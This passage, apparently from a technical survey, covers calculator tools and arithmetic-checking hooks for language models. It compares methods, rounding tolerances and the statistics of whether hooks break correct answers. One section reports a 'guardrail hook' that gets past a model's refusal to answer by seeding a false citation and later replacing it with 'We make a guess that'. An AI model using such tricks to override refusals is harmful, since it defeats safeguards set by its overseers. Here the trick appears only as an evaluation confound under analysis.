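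*Expanding the Action Space of LLMs to Reason Beyond Language* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that opens the calculator with an extra action instead of writing the call as text. The model can then only press calculator buttons until it presses the equals sign. If all its attempts at a problem fail, the training method goes back to each one and forces the calculator open partway through, preferably where the model was already likely to write "calculate". If the forced version does better, training makes such calls more likely.

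Yue and colleagues reported a 26.3% gain over text-based methods on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player uses basic arithmetic to reach a target from a few given numbers, using each number once. For example, a player given 99, 11, 46 and 48 can reach 44 with (99 − 11) ÷ (48 − 46).

In *Learning to Use Tools*, Xu and Wang (2026) kept the calls in the text and studied Countdown in more detail. They first prepared solutions for the model to imitate. If an existing solution contained a wrong sum, they cut it off there, inserted a calculator call with the right value and had a model write several endings. They kept the shortest ending that reached a correct answer. If a solution was already right, they added a call at the end to confirm it.

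Reinforcement learning came next, with rewards based only on the final answer. One method, RLOO, compares each attempt with the average of the other attempts at the same puzzle. Another, DAPO, also discards any puzzle where all the attempts succeed or all fail, since these give no clue about which attempts to imitate. This removed 60.7% of the groups of attempts. Xu and Wang tested the models on 1,024 new puzzles, with these results for a single attempt:

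| Training | No calculator | With calculator |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 26.4% | 35.8% |
| Imitation, then RLOO | 50.6% | 56.6% |
| Imitation, then DAPO | not tested | 66.0% |

The calculator added nine points after imitation alone and six after RLOO. Reinforcement learning added far more than the calculator did, presumably because much of the difficulty in Countdown is finding the right combination. During RLOO training, the average number of calculator calls rose from less than one per attempt to about one, although the model got no reward for making them.

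DAPO training mostly made the model more reliable on puzzles it could already solve. Its success rate on a single attempt nearly doubled, but it could solve few new puzzles. With the calculator, the imitation-only model solved 73.7% of puzzles at least once in 16 attempts, and the DAPO model solved 76.6%.

### What the model still has to do

With most of these methods, the model still has to identify when it needs help. Mohsenvand compared two ways of getting Qwen3.5-0.8B to use the grid during a conversation. With four examples in the prompt, the model used the grid in 81% of the cases that called for it, and after special training in 99%. But the training lowered its accuracy from 54.9% to 49.1% on GSM8K problems that Mohsenvand had not used during development. Accuracy also fell on the problems where the model never used the grid.

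A model may not use a calculator it has been given, and the wording of the prompt can affect whether it does. *Toolformer* reports that its model's decision to make a call was often sensitive to the exact phrasing of the question. In *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026), a Gemma 3 model never used the calculator under instructions written for Qwen3 models. With new instructions, it initially used the calculator for 12.2% of the problems. *Distilling Tool Knowledge into Language Models via Back-Translated Traces* (2025) describes models that worked a problem entirely by hand even though they had a suitable tool.

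A model may also fail to use other tools that would help it. In *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), Mistral Small 3.1 never searched the web when searching was optional, although requiring it to search raised its score from 0.70 to 0.83. Other models call tools unnecessarily.

A model that does use the calculator can still give it the wrong calculation. In one problem that Cobbe and colleagues used, Bob spends $27,000 on books for three schools, at $500 per hundred books. One of their models divided 27,000 by 500 to get 54, then divided by three and answered 18 books per school. The calculator did both divisions correctly, but 54 was the number of hundred-book batches, so the right answer was 1,800 books per school. Newer models make this kind of mistake too. Mohsenvand's trained model wrote the wrong calculation for about 7% of word problems.

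Apart from PAL, these methods also let the model do arithmetic in prose, where no calculator runs. Even in PAL, a model could work out a number itself and put it straight into the program. In the solution that Xu and Wang print for the 99, 11, 46 and 48 puzzle, the model tried several combinations in prose, wrote 48 − 46 = 2, 99 − 11 = 88 and 88 ÷ 2 = 44, and only then sent the full expression to the calculator. Those results were all right, but if it had written 99 − 11 = 86, it would probably have dropped the combination that works and never called the calculator. Their model without a calculator made this kind of mistake on the same puzzle, writing −5 + 11 = −4, and then gave a wrong answer.

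## How does a program check arithmetic the model has already written?

A calculator hook checks arithmetic that a model does in prose without calling a calculator. It decides whether new text is worth checking, extracts the calculations, recomputes them and intervenes if one is wrong.

```
text = question
interventions = 0

while the model has not finished:
    new = next piece of text from the model
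    text = text + new
    if new is worth checking:                     # 1. decide
        for each calculation in new:              # 2. extract
            verdict = recompute(calculation)      # 3. recompute
            if verdict is "fails" and interventions < limit:
                text = intervene(text, calculation)   # 4. intervene
                interventions = interventions + 1
                stop checking this piece
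```

The hooks built by de Mijolla and colleagues and by Elimelech and colleagues both use SymPy, a Python library for algebra and arithmetic, to test individual calculations. In *interwhen*, Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues (2026) describe a more general system that can check any claim for which someone has written a test. They tried it on puzzles and on models that use tools, so the last column below adapts their method to the leaflet problem, where the model has written 47 × 386 = 18,042.

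| Stage | de Mijolla and colleagues | Elimelech and colleagues | Bhat and colleagues, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide | A small model labels the sentence as containing mathematics | The program scans all new text | The program looks at regular intervals |
| Extract | GPT-3.5 copies out the calculation | A text pattern matches the calculation | A copy of the model reports its latest calculation |
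| Recompute | SymPy gets 18,142, so the check fails | SymPy gets 18,142, so the check fails | A test program gets 18,142, so the check fails |
| Intervene | GPT-3.5 puts 18,142 in the sentence and cuts what follows | The program keeps the line, cuts what follows and adds a message | The program cuts what the model wrote during the check and adds a message |

### Deciding when to look

De Mijolla and colleagues stop the model at the end of every sentence. A quick test, which they call a trigger, then determines whether the hook should run. The trigger uses curie, a small OpenAI model of the time. Its prompt lists seven sentences labeled as containing mathematics or not, followed by the new sentence. One example, which gives the population of the United States in 2005, is labeled "no mathematics" because it contains numbers but no calculation. The hook runs if the log-probability of the label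 "contains mathematics" is above −0.14, or a probability of about 87%. On math problems, about 70% of sentences passed this test.

The trigger mainly saves money, since each run of the hook takes several calls to a larger model. Running the hook on sentences with nothing to check did no measurable harm in tests. A fixed rule that looks for mathematical symbols could also serve as a trigger.

Elimelech and colleagues don't need a trigger, because searching for a text pattern takes little enough computation to do continuously. When the model is solving a puzzle, Bhat and colleagues' system checks the text after every 40 paragraph breaks. That suits models that reason at length, but a three-line solution to the leaflet problem would end before the first check. On some puzzles, the system also checks the final answer.

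### Copying the calculation

De Mijolla and colleagues use GPT-3.5 to copy the calculations out of the sentence, one per line. In a separate call, GPT-3.5 turns each calculation into a line of Python, leaving out dollar signs and other units, so that "13,900dollarsx10books = 139,000" becomes `13900*10 == 139000`.

A language model may correct a mistake as it copies the line. SymPy would then receive a true equation, and the mistake would stay in the text. The prompt therefore tells GPT-3.5 to keep every number unchanged. In one of its examples, the model has to copy 13^9 = 117, even though 13⁹ is about 10.6 billion. *General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting* (2024) describes a similar extraction step, which helped to pick the best of 40 finished solutions. Its prompt forbids any additional calculation, and its printed example keeps the error in 87 − 32 = 40.

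A regular expression, a pattern describing what a piece of text must look like, only finds text and can't correct it, but it can find the wrong piece. Suppose the printer also has 1,500 leaflets in stock and the model writes 1,500 + 47 × 386 = 19,642, which is right. If the pattern looks for two numbers, an operator and a result, the program would pick out 47 × 386 = 19,642 and report an error. If the pattern doesn't allow for commas, the program would read the result in 47 × 386 = 18,142 as 18.

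A program that checks arithmetic during generation must also handle numbers that may arrive in parts. If the model writes 18142 as the tokens 181 and 42, the text briefly reads 47 × 386 = 181. Elimelech and colleagues extract an expression only once it is complete.

Pattern matching also misses some calculations. In *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, Zhang (2026) used a program to check finished GSM8K solutions before training a model on them. The program looked for text of the form A + B = C, with any of the four basic operations. It found at least one calculation it could read in 79.1% of one set of solutions with correct answers. With added patterns for dollar amounts, percentages and equalities written in words, it found about 15% more calculations, but the trained model's accuracy barely changed.

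Bhat and colleagues extract claims by forking the model, which means starting a second continuation from the same text. The fork answers a question about the reasoning so far, while the original keeps writing without the fork's answer in its context.

One of their tests is the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. Given 1, 5, 5 and 5, for example, the player can write 5 × (5 − 1 ÷ 5). The program ends the fork's reasoning and begins a sentence about the expression found so far, which the fork completes in about 20 tokens. An ordinary program then checks that the expression equals 24 and uses each number exactly once. It can catch an expression that uses the wrong numbers, which a calculator can't, because the rules of the game define a right answer. In the leaflet problem, nobody has told the program how the answer should relate to the crates and depots, so it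 can only test the arithmetic.

Forking can recover information that is hard to find with a pattern, such as a position in a maze the model has described partly in prose. In about 12,000 such extractions, the fork gave a wrong value five times and no value 15 times. Extraction errors might be more common when the original text contains an arithmetic mistake, because the fork could write 18,142 where the original has 18,042.

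### Equations that only look wrong

Even an exact copy can mislead a calculator, because models use the equals sign in several ways.

| Text | Why a simple check goes wrong | A possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 = 0.33 | The two sides are not exactly equal | Accept a correct rounding |
| 160 minutes = 9,600 seconds | Without the units, it reads 160 = 9,600 | Apply the conversion factor |
| 100 − 20% = 80 | If 20% becomes 0.2, the left side is 99.8 | Work out what the percentage refers to |
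| (13 − 4) × 9 = 9 × 9 = 81 | One line contains two equations | Split it into pairs |
| x = 5 | The line gives x a value | Skip equations with a lone symbol on one side |
| x² + 2x + 1 = 0 | The equation is true only for x = −1 | Skip equations with different symbols on the two sides |
| Suppose 47 × 386 = 18,042 | The model may be about to reject it | Read the surrounding text |

De Mijolla et al. and Elimelech et al. both split chained equalities into pairs. This works for the chain in the table, but people often write a running calculation instead, such as 47 × 386 = 18,142 − 1,500 = 16,642. Both results are right, but the first pair equates 18,142 with 16,642, so the check reports an error. That is a false alarm if the aim is to find arithmetic slips, although the notation could be considered incorrect.

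Elimelech and colleagues handle x = 5 and x² + 2x + 1 = 0 with filters that they apply before checking. These filters are rules of thumb, and they can both miss errors and cause false alarms. The program skips the identity sin²x + cos²x = 1 because x appears only on the left, so it would also skip the incorrect version sin²x + cos²x = 2. It does check 2x + 3 = x + 7, which has x on both sides. It would try a value such as x = 1, get 5 on the left and 8 on the right, and report an error, even though the model may be about to solve the equation, whose solution is x = 4.

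The program also doesn't account for the problem's assumptions. For example, √(4x²) = 2x is true when x is a length, but the program may test it with negative numbers, for which it is false.

Units cause less trouble if the checker keeps track of them. Gull and colleagues compare the two sides of a conversion only after applying its factor. *Neuro-symbolic PRM* (2026) describes a checker for scientific reasoning that requires each step to list its values and units in a fixed format. A Python library called Pint then checks that the units agree, treating joules and kg·m²/s² as the same. The fixed format avoids the extraction problem, but the model can no longer write its steps in ordinary prose.

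Hegde converts percentages to a single form before comparing the numbers in a solution with those in the question. That lets a program match 20% with 0.2, but it doesn't handle 100 − 20% = 80, where 20% means 20% of 100.

### How close does a rounded result have to be?

The simplest way to allow for rounding is to accept any result within a fixed distance of the true value. Zhang used a tolerance of one millionth, under which 1/3 = 0.33 fails and 1/3 = 0.333333 passes. To allow for occasional parsing failures, the program accepted a solution if at least 80% of its calculations passed. One failure was therefore acceptable in a solution with five calculations but not in one with three.

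*Neuro-symbolic PRM* uses a relative tolerance, accepting a result if its difference from the true value, divided by the true value, is less than 0.00001. This rejects 1/3 = 0.33, which is off by 1%, but accepts some real errors in large numbers. If a model writes 3,977,391 + 48 = 3,977,429, the result is 10 too small, a relative error of only 0.0000025. A tolerance loose enough to accept 1/3 = 0.33 would accept much larger errors, such as 47 × 386 = 18,042, where a lost carry makes the product 0.55% too small.

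Gull and colleagues avoid the problem by accepting a result only if it is the correct rounding to the number of digits shown.

| Rule | 1/3 = 0.33 | 1/3 = 0.34 | 47 × 386 = 18,042 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 0.000001 | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Within 0.001% | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Within 1.5% | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Correct at the precision shown | Passes | Fails | Fails |

Only the last rule gives the right result for all three. It also counts final zeros as part of a number's stated precision. In one of their examples, 0.92979 to the power of 2/3 can be written as 0.9526 but not as 0.95300, because it is 0.95263 to five decimals.

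Rounding early in a solution can still make a later line look wrong. A model that rounded 1/3 to 0.33 might write 0.33 × 300 = 100, where a calculator gets 99. But 0.33 could stand for anything between 0.325 and 0.335, which puts the product between 97.5 and 100.5. Gull and colleagues require no more precision in a result than its inputs can determine, so 100 should pass.

Their program flagged none of the 6,875 calculations it read in the 2,250 reference solutions. That is a good sign, though the solutions came from templates and were probably tidier than a model's own writing. The rule would also reject some sensible roundings. A printer packing 100 leaflets into crates of 48 needs three crates, so a model may write 100 ÷ 48 = 3. The rule would reject this because the quotient, 2.08, rounds to 2.

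De Mijolla and colleagues include 4000/1.4 = 2857.14 among their example sentences but don't describe any tolerance for rounding. A strict Python comparison of the two sides would evaluate to false. Adding more decimals to the result would do little harm, but the hook would also cut the rest of the sentence, and the model would have to rewrite that part.

### Four verdicts, one of which leads to action

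The checker that Elimelech and colleagues built returns one of four verdicts: the equation holds, it fails, the program can't evaluate it, or the check runs out of time. For plain numbers, the program compares the values of the two sides. For expressions with symbols, it first substitutes sample numbers for the symbols. Given (x + 3)² = x² + 9, it might try x = 2, get 25 and 13, and return "fails". This is often faster than rearranging one side into the other, which SymPy can't always do. But "holds" then means only that the two sides agreed at the values tested.

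The program intervenes only when the verdict is "fails". If it can't read a line or finish checking it, that doesn't show the line is wrong, and stopping the model each time would interrupt a lot of correct work. As a result, the program misses any errors in those lines, and they stay in the text. Bhat and colleagues follow the same policy with three verdicts: true, false and unknown. "Unknown" covers cases where the model hasn't yet written enough for the test to run. In Zhang's method, a solution with no readable calculation passes the arithmetic test automatically.

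In the Game of 24, the program can also act on a successful check. If the fork reports a correct expression, the program adds a note that it is verified, and the model stops reasoning and gives it as the answer. The model can stop there because the check covers the whole solution. A calculator hook can't end the reasoning after confirming 47 × 386 = 18,142, because the model may still have to subtract the spoiled leaflets.

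### Silent repair or a message

After a failed check, de Mijolla and colleagues give GPT-3.5 the sentence and the corrected calculation, and ask it to correct the sentence with as few changes as possible. Another call then removes everything after the calculation. For example, "47 × 386 = 18,042, so there are 18,042 leaflets" would become "47 × 386 = 18,142". The model continues from there as if it had written the right number itself.

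Elimelech and colleagues leave the faulty line in place, delete what comes after it and add a short message in the model's own voice. For the leaflet problem, the message would be: "Wait, the line above is not correct: the left-hand side is 18142, but the right-hand side is 18042. Let me redo that step." The model then has to make the correction.

The message is meant to point out an error without supplying the solution. In algebra, its two numbers are the values of each side at a test point, so the model still has to find the right formula. In plain arithmetic, however, the value of the left-hand side is the right answer. A hook that left out the numbers would make the model recalculate, but there seems little reason to withhold an answer the program has already computed.

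A silent repair doesn't depend on how the model responds to an error message. But the hook has to supply the correction, which is easy for a sum and much harder for faulty algebra. The repair also works only if the mistake is in the result. Suppose the model multiplies 47 by 386 correctly but swaps two digits when writing the line, giving 47 × 368 = 18,142. A silent repair changes the result to 17,296, which makes the equation true but the final answer wrong. If the hook sends a message instead, the model may correct the swapped digits.

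Messages also have a drawback, because the corrected text contains both 18,042 and 18,142, and the model has to keep using the right one. Bhat and colleagues leave even more of the faulty reasoning in place, because they roll back to the point where they forked the model, and the error may be many lines earlier. Their message therefore repeats the failed expression. In the Game of 24, it also rules out reusing that expression and proposes a completely different combination.

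That is strong advice if the checker is mistaken, so Bhat and colleagues propose milder wording where false alarms are likely, such as "consider this suggestion if appropriate". They support this with a simple mathematical model in which the reasoning is either on track or off track at each step. In it, checking never lowers the chance of being on track if messages about real errors help and false alarms either never occur or are no more likely to throw the language model off than no message would be. The proof also assumes that on-track reasoning is at least as likely as off-track reasoning to be on track at the next step.

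### Waiting or running alongside

In the design by de Mijolla and colleagues, the model pauses while the hook runs. Each sentence that sets off the trigger requires at least two calls to GPT-3.5, and a failed check requires two more. The OpenAI interface they used also had to reprocess the whole text for each new sentence.

Elimelech and colleagues let the model keep writing on a graphics processor while an ordinary processor does the checking. They compare this to a chip design technique in which a processor predicts which instructions will come next, starts running them and discards the work if the prediction was wrong. Their hook treats each line as correct until a check fails. A check takes 22 to 25 milliseconds of processor time. A model that writes 40 tokens a second produces about one token in that time, so there is little to delete. Rollbacks discarded between 1.4 and 15.6 tokens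 on average, depending on the model.

Forking takes longer because the fork has to write something before the program can test it, about 20 tokens in the Game of 24 and about 300 in the maze task. The original model keeps writing in the meantime. If the check fails, the program deletes the text the original wrote during the check. If the check passes, the original loses no time, although the forks use computing power.

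Bhat and colleagues make the model wait before a tool call that would change something outside the conversation, such as a database entry. A rollback can delete text, but it can't undo that change.

A very fast check can also come too soon. A model may write "Is 47 × 386 = 18,042? No, I dropped a carry", or try a value to rule it out. A program that reads only the equation can intervene before the model has written "No". Waiting for the end of the sentence wouldn't help here, because "No" comes in the next one. A longer delay would let the model correct some of its own mistakes, but it would also give a real error more time to affect what follows.

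### Limits on repeated interventions

De Mijolla and colleagues let the calculator hook run only once after each new sentence, so it doesn't check the sentence it has rewritten. Without this limit, the hook and the model could keep correcting the same line forever.

Elimelech and colleagues allow three rollbacks per question, after which the model finishes without help. Their program also keeps a list of equations it has checked and doesn't check them again, so the model can mention the faulty line while correcting it. Taken literally, this rule also means that if the model responds to the message by writing 47 × 386 = 18,042 again, the program leaves the line in place.

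Bhat and colleagues allow five corrections. If the check still fails, the system outputs "No solution" instead of the model's answer. This suits users who would rather have no answer than a wrong one. But if the checker keeps rejecting a correct step, the system gives no answer even when the model would have reached the right one.

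## Does a calculator hook leave easy arithmetic unharmed?

De Mijolla and colleagues tested their calculator hook on GSM8K, where the numbers are small and a calculator has little to fix. The model got 400 of 500 questions right with the hook and 399 without it, and they concluded that the hook does no harm. It may well be harmless, but the totals would be the same if it had broken dozens of right answers and fixed one more than it broke.

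### One model and four methods

De Mijolla and colleagues used gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, a 2023 version of the model behind ChatGPT. To control costs, they drew 500 questions at random from each problem set. Every method started from the same three worked examples, rewritten in that method's format. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly.

The hook was compared with a plain chain of thought, with PAL, in which the model writes a Python program, and with ReAct, in which the model calls the calculator itself. The filtered set contains the 326 GSM-Hard questions left after removing those with negative or fractional answers.

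| Correct answers | Plain chain of thought | ReAct | PAL | Calculator hook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.8% | 74.6% | 78.8% | 80.0% |
| GSM-Hard | 44.2% | 43.4% | 55.8% | 52.2% |
| GSM-Hard, filtered | 53.4% | 53.1% | 57.7% | 58.9% |

On GSM-Hard, the hook answered 40 more questions correctly than the plain chain of thought, a gain of 8 points. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large. PAL beat the hook on the full set, and de Mijolla and colleagues suggest that absurd numbers disrupt a model less when it writes a program. On the filtered set, the hook beat PAL by four questions, which is too few to rank them.

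The plain and checked runs used the same prompt, so the comparison between them is fair. But the prompt includes instructions to write out every calculation and put at most one in each step, which suits a checker well. A model that followed a looser format would probably leave fewer calculations for the hook to check.

### ReAct and its fixed format

ReAct is a way of prompting a model to use tools, which Yao, Zhao and colleagues introduced in *ReAct* (2022). The model writes a thought, then an action, and a program adds the result as an observation. It remains the dominant way to prompt agents that use tools, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Yao and colleagues mainly had the model look up facts, play a text game and shop online. De Mijolla and colleagues gave it a calculator. One of their examples asks what Weng earns for 50 minutes of babysitting at $12 an hour:

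| Part | Source | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Thought | Model | A plan to find Weng's pay per minute first |
| Action | Model | Calculator[12/60] |
| Observation | Calculator | 12/60=0.2 |
| Thought | Model | A plan to multiply by the 50 minutes |
| Action | Model | Calculator[50*0.2] |
| Observation | Calculator | 50*0.2=10 |
| Thought | Model | The total, $10 |
| Action | Model | Finish[10] |

With ReAct, the model got 26 fewer GSM8K questions right than with a plain chain of thought. It also did no better on GSM-Hard, even though it had a working calculator and the hook's results show that a calculator could help there. De Mijolla and colleagues suspect the cause is ReAct's strict format, which looks very different from the text the model was trained on, but they did not test this.

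Yao and colleagues had noticed a similar problem on HotpotQA, a set of trivia questions that each require facts from at least two Wikipedia passages. They read a sample of wrong answers and found that reasoning errors caused 47% of them with ReAct and 16% with a chain of thought. The two methods failed about equally often, so ReAct produced more reasoning errors overall. One common error was to keep repeating the same thought and action. They thought ReAct's fixed structure made the model less flexible.

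Studies of other formats give the guess some support. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) reports that very strict layouts can hinder reasoning. With a looser request, for JSON (a common data format) with no prescribed layout, Gemini 1.5 Flash did about as well on GSM8K as it did in ordinary text, scoring 89.7% and 89.3% respectively. *The Format Tax* (2026) reports that required formats lower accuracy in most open-weight models but hardly at all in recent closed ones. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), the effects on GSM8K are only about four points in either direction.

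This evidence concerns data formats, so it applies to ReAct only by analogy. The 5.2-point loss on GSM8K is barely statistically significant if the two runs are treated as independent samples. A better test would keep ReAct's format but have the model fill in the observations itself, which would separate the harm from the format from the benefit of the calculator.

### What 400 against 399 can rule out

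De Mijolla and colleagues call the hook "non-intrusive" and say it "performs validation in a fault-free way". How much harm could they have missed?

If the two runs were independent samples of n questions each, with accuracies p₁ and p₂, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be

margin = 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n).

On 500 questions, the model scored 79.8% without the hook and 80.0% with it. The 95% margin of error on the difference is 5.0 points, so the hook could be lowering accuracy by almost five points or raising it by slightly more than five.

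That margin is usually too wide, because both runs answered the same questions. A hard question tends to defeat both and an easy one tends to defeat neither, so comparing the runs question by question removes much of the noise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends such paired comparisons wherever they are practicable. Let R be the number of answers that were wrong in the plain run and right in the checked one, and B the number that went the other way. Then

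change in accuracy = (R − B)/n

margin = 1.96 × √(R + B − (R − B)²/n)/n.

The published scores show that R − B is one, but the margin depends almost entirely on R + B, which de Mijolla and colleagues do not report.

| Repaired | Broken | Share of right answers broken | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 1.3% | 0.2 ± 1.3 points |
| 20 | 19 | 4.8% | 0.2 ± 2.4 points |
| 41 | 40 | 10.0% | 0.2 ± 3.5 points |
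| 101 | 100 | 25.1% | 0.2 ± 5.6 points |

The first row, if true, would be good evidence that the hook is safe on easy problems. The last row is implausibly pessimistic but consistent with the totals. The plain run got 101 questions wrong, so the hook can't have repaired more than 101.

The middle rows come from other comparisons. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) collected results for models before and after compression, which reduces the memory they need. On GSM8K, the two versions typically differed on 7.7% of questions, or about 39 in 500. The third row uses a rule of thumb from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) for comparing two different models. It puts the standard error of the difference at about √(p(1 − p)/n), which makes the margin 3.5 points here.

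A checked run and a plain run share one model, so I would expect them to disagree less often than two different models do.

Chance still plays a part, but de Mijolla and colleagues don't report the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens. If the model always picked the most likely token, the two runs should match until the hook's first change. Wang found that random variation between runs usually exceeds the noise from the choice of questions, so running each question several times and averaging the results can make a comparison much more sensitive.

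### How many questions would be enough?

A test that finds no difference has not shown that there is none. As Singh points out, with few enough questions nothing is detectable. The remedy is to decide in advance how large a loss would matter, and then to use enough questions to rule it out. Singh's planning formula comes to about

n = 6.18 × d/m²,

where d is the share of questions on which the two runs disagree and m is the largest acceptable loss. If the hook really makes no difference, n questions give an 80% chance of ruling out a loss of m, at the usual 5% risk of wrongly passing a hook that does lose that much.

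Singh calculates that a limit of two points needs 1,184 questions, given GSM8K's typical disagreement. That is more than twice as many as de Mijolla and colleagues used, but GSM8K has enough, with 1,319 test questions. A limit of one point needs four times as many, about 4,700, so it would require repeated runs. About 340 questions would be enough for the two-point limit if the hook changed only eleven answers in 500, as in the first row of the table.

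Models with similar total scores often differ on many individual questions. Singh looked at 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals. The two scores were identical in 145 of them, but in 128 of those the models got different questions right. In a separate experiment on 1,000 GSM8K questions, two compressed versions of Qwen2.5-7B scored 74.3% and 73.7%. Switching from the first to the second changed 9.1% of the answers from right to wrong and 8.5% from wrong to right.

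### The missing count

Broken answers matter most for a better model, which has few wrong answers to repair. If the hook repaired six answers and broke five here, a model that starts with 485 of 500 questions right would lose about one percentage point at the same rates.

We can learn more from totals when the method restricts what can change. *Correction and Corruption* describes a procedure that raised GPT-4 from 191 to 195 right answers out of 200 and never changed an answer already known to be right, so it must have repaired exactly four. With the randomness turned off, the calculator hook can't break an answer in a solution it never edited, so a log of its edits could similarly give an upper limit on the number of answers it broke: the number of solutions it edited.

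Newer work on answer checking reports both how much checking fixes and how much it spoils. In *When Self-Verification Hurts* (2026), a study of financial questions, an ordinary round of self-checking fixed 8.1% of the requirements the first draft missed and spoiled 6.7% of those it met. A method called CAR, which first decides whether a draft needs repair, fixed 14.6% and spoiled 2.1%. In the drafts it sent for repair, it spoiled 5.3%. A calculator hook that rarely intervenes could likewise spoil few answers on average but a larger share of those where it intervenes.

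In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), GPT-3.5 reviewed its own GSM8K answers without outside help. It kept 74.7% of them, and when a change affected correctness, it more often made a right answer wrong than a wrong one right. The hook uses an exact calculator, but it still relies on GPT-3.5 to copy the calculation and rewrite the sentence. Its instructions let GPT-3.5 leave the sentence unchanged if the corrected calculation seems irrelevant.

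### A calculator that lowered scores

An older experiment shows that correcting arithmetic can reduce accuracy on easy problems. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), a Python program recalculated the equations in finished solutions, without the model writing anything new. Whenever a result changed, the program replaced the old number in later equations. One of the test sets, ASDiv, has school problems that take fewer steps than those in GSM8K.

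| Without → with the calculator | GSM8K | ASDiv |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 46.9% → 49.6% | 71.3% → 71.1% |
| Codex | 63.1% → 65.4% | 80.4% → 80.0% |
| PaLM 540B | 56.9% → 58.6% | 73.9% → 72.6% |

The program worked on the same solutions, so random variation from generating new ones can't explain the lower ASDiv scores. The calculator must have introduced more wrong answers than it corrected. The losses are small, and the same three models gained slightly on SVAMP and MAWPS, two other sets of short problems. Two weaker models gained a great deal on ASDiv, where they had more arithmetic errors to fix.

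The researchers also read 50 GSM8K solutions in which another model, LaMDA, had reached the right answer, and two of these suggest how the damage can happen. In one, a third of 60 workers quit, then ten more did. LaMDA wrote 60 − 1/3 = 40, then 40 − 10 = 30. A calculator would change the 40 to 59.67, making the final answer 49.67. In the other, LaMDA calculated a discount of 20 cents a gallon on ten gallons as 20 × 10 = 2 dollars. A calculator would change the 2 to 200, and subtracting that from the $30 bill would give −$170.

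A hook that reads these equations literally would make the same first change. The model would then continue from the new number, so it might detect that something was wrong, which the 2022 program could not do.

### Did another hook help on GSM-Hard?

De Mijolla and colleagues also built a guardrail hook for cases where the model declines to answer. The hook starts a sentence with a false citation, lets the model finish it, and then replaces the citation with "We make a guess that". If this hook was active in the mathematics runs, some of the gain on GSM-Hard may have come from getting the model to answer rather than from the calculator.

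The paper mentions only the calculator hook when it introduces those runs, which suggests that the hook ran alone, but it never states that the guardrail was off. Subtracting the filtered results from the full ones shows where the gain occurred.

| Correct answers | 326 questions kept by the filter | 174 questions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chain of thought | 174 (53.4%) | 47 (27.0%) |
| ReAct | 173 (53.1%) | 44 (25.3%) |
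| PAL | 188 (57.7%) | 91 (52.3%) |
| Calculator hook | 192 (58.9%) | 69 (39.7%) |

More than half of the hook's gain, 22 of 40 questions, came from questions with negative or fractional answers, where an active guardrail would probably help most. But PAL gained twice as much on them without a guardrail, and fractional answers involve awkward decimals that a calculator handles well.

The calculator's benefit could also be larger than it looks. The hooks require the model to write one sentence at a time, and de Mijolla and colleagues found that this made GPT-3.5 refuse more often. If the guardrail was off, those extra refusals would have offset some of the calculator's benefit. The filtered set avoids some of these problems, but the hook's 5.5-point lead over the plain chain of thought there is within the margin of error of 7.6 points, if the runs are treated as independent.

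### Multiplying two answers

In another experiment, De Mijolla and colleagues combined hooks that could check calculations, search Wikipedia and intervene when the model declined to answer. Each question joined a GSM8K problem to a HotpotQA question and asked for the product of the two answers. One worked example multiplies the population of Chichester, New Hampshire, 2,523, by a film-maker's profit of $448,000 to get 1,130,304,000.

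The model got 19.0% of these questions right with a plain chain of thought, 30.3% with ReAct and 46.3% with the hooks. These percentages are consistent with a set of 300 questions, although de Mijolla and colleagues say they normally use 500. ReAct had room for only one worked example because its examples include long search results.

| | Plain | ReAct | Hooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right answers reached the final multiplication | 106 | 93 | 142 |
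| The product was also right | 57 | 91 | 139 |

Without a calculator, the model got the product wrong in almost half of the cases where it had the right numbers. With ReAct or the hooks, it got about 98% of the products right. If the plain run had multiplied that well, it would have scored about 35% instead of 19%. So the calculator accounts for at least 16 of the 27 points that the hooks gained, and most of the rest presumably came from better facts. On HotpotQA alone, the hooks raised accuracy from 28.0% to 39.0%, and on a similar set, 2WikiMultihopQA, from 28.8% to 47.0%.

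ReAct used its calculator just as successfully for the final multiplication, but it sometimes failed to use the answers it had already found. Of the 117 questions where it solved both parts, it used both answers in the multiplication in only 93. De Mijolla and colleagues think the long text of examples and search results distracted the model.

This experiment also includes a second test of the calculator hook on GSM8K problems, this time certainly without other hooks. When de Mijolla and colleagues ran the GSM8K parts separately, the model got 238 of 300 right with a plain chain of thought, 244 with the calculator hook and 235 with all the hooks. The selected problems have larger answers than usual, which gave the calculator more chance to help. The six extra right answers are encouraging, but they are a gain of only two percentage points, and the margin of error for independent samples is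 more than six. There is again no count of answers the hook broke.

### More checking, more cost

If the hook's interventions did harm, accuracy might fall as it checked more sentences. De Mijolla and colleagues also tried trigger thresholds at which the calculator hook ran on 20–30%, about 50% and 90–95% of sentences, instead of the usual 70%. Accuracy fell towards that of a plain chain of thought at the lower rates, and did not fall at the highest. This is some reassurance that needless checks are harmless, but most of the additional sentences probably contained no calculation for the hook to change.

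De Mijolla and colleagues chose the normal threshold by looking at a handful of typical sentences, and they recommend checking more often if the budget allows. They give no prices, token counts or running times for the extra checks.

No one appears to have repeated the experiment, either with the same model or with a newer one.

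## What does checking gain with newer models and harder mathematics?

De Mijolla and colleagues tested their hook on a 2023 model and school problems. In November 2026, Elimelech and colleagues reported results for three newer models on university mathematics. Accuracy rose for all three, by 1.4 to 5.6 percentage points. But the checker also interrupted many answers that would have been right anyway, and the smallest model became barely more reliable.

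### Three models and 2,700 problems

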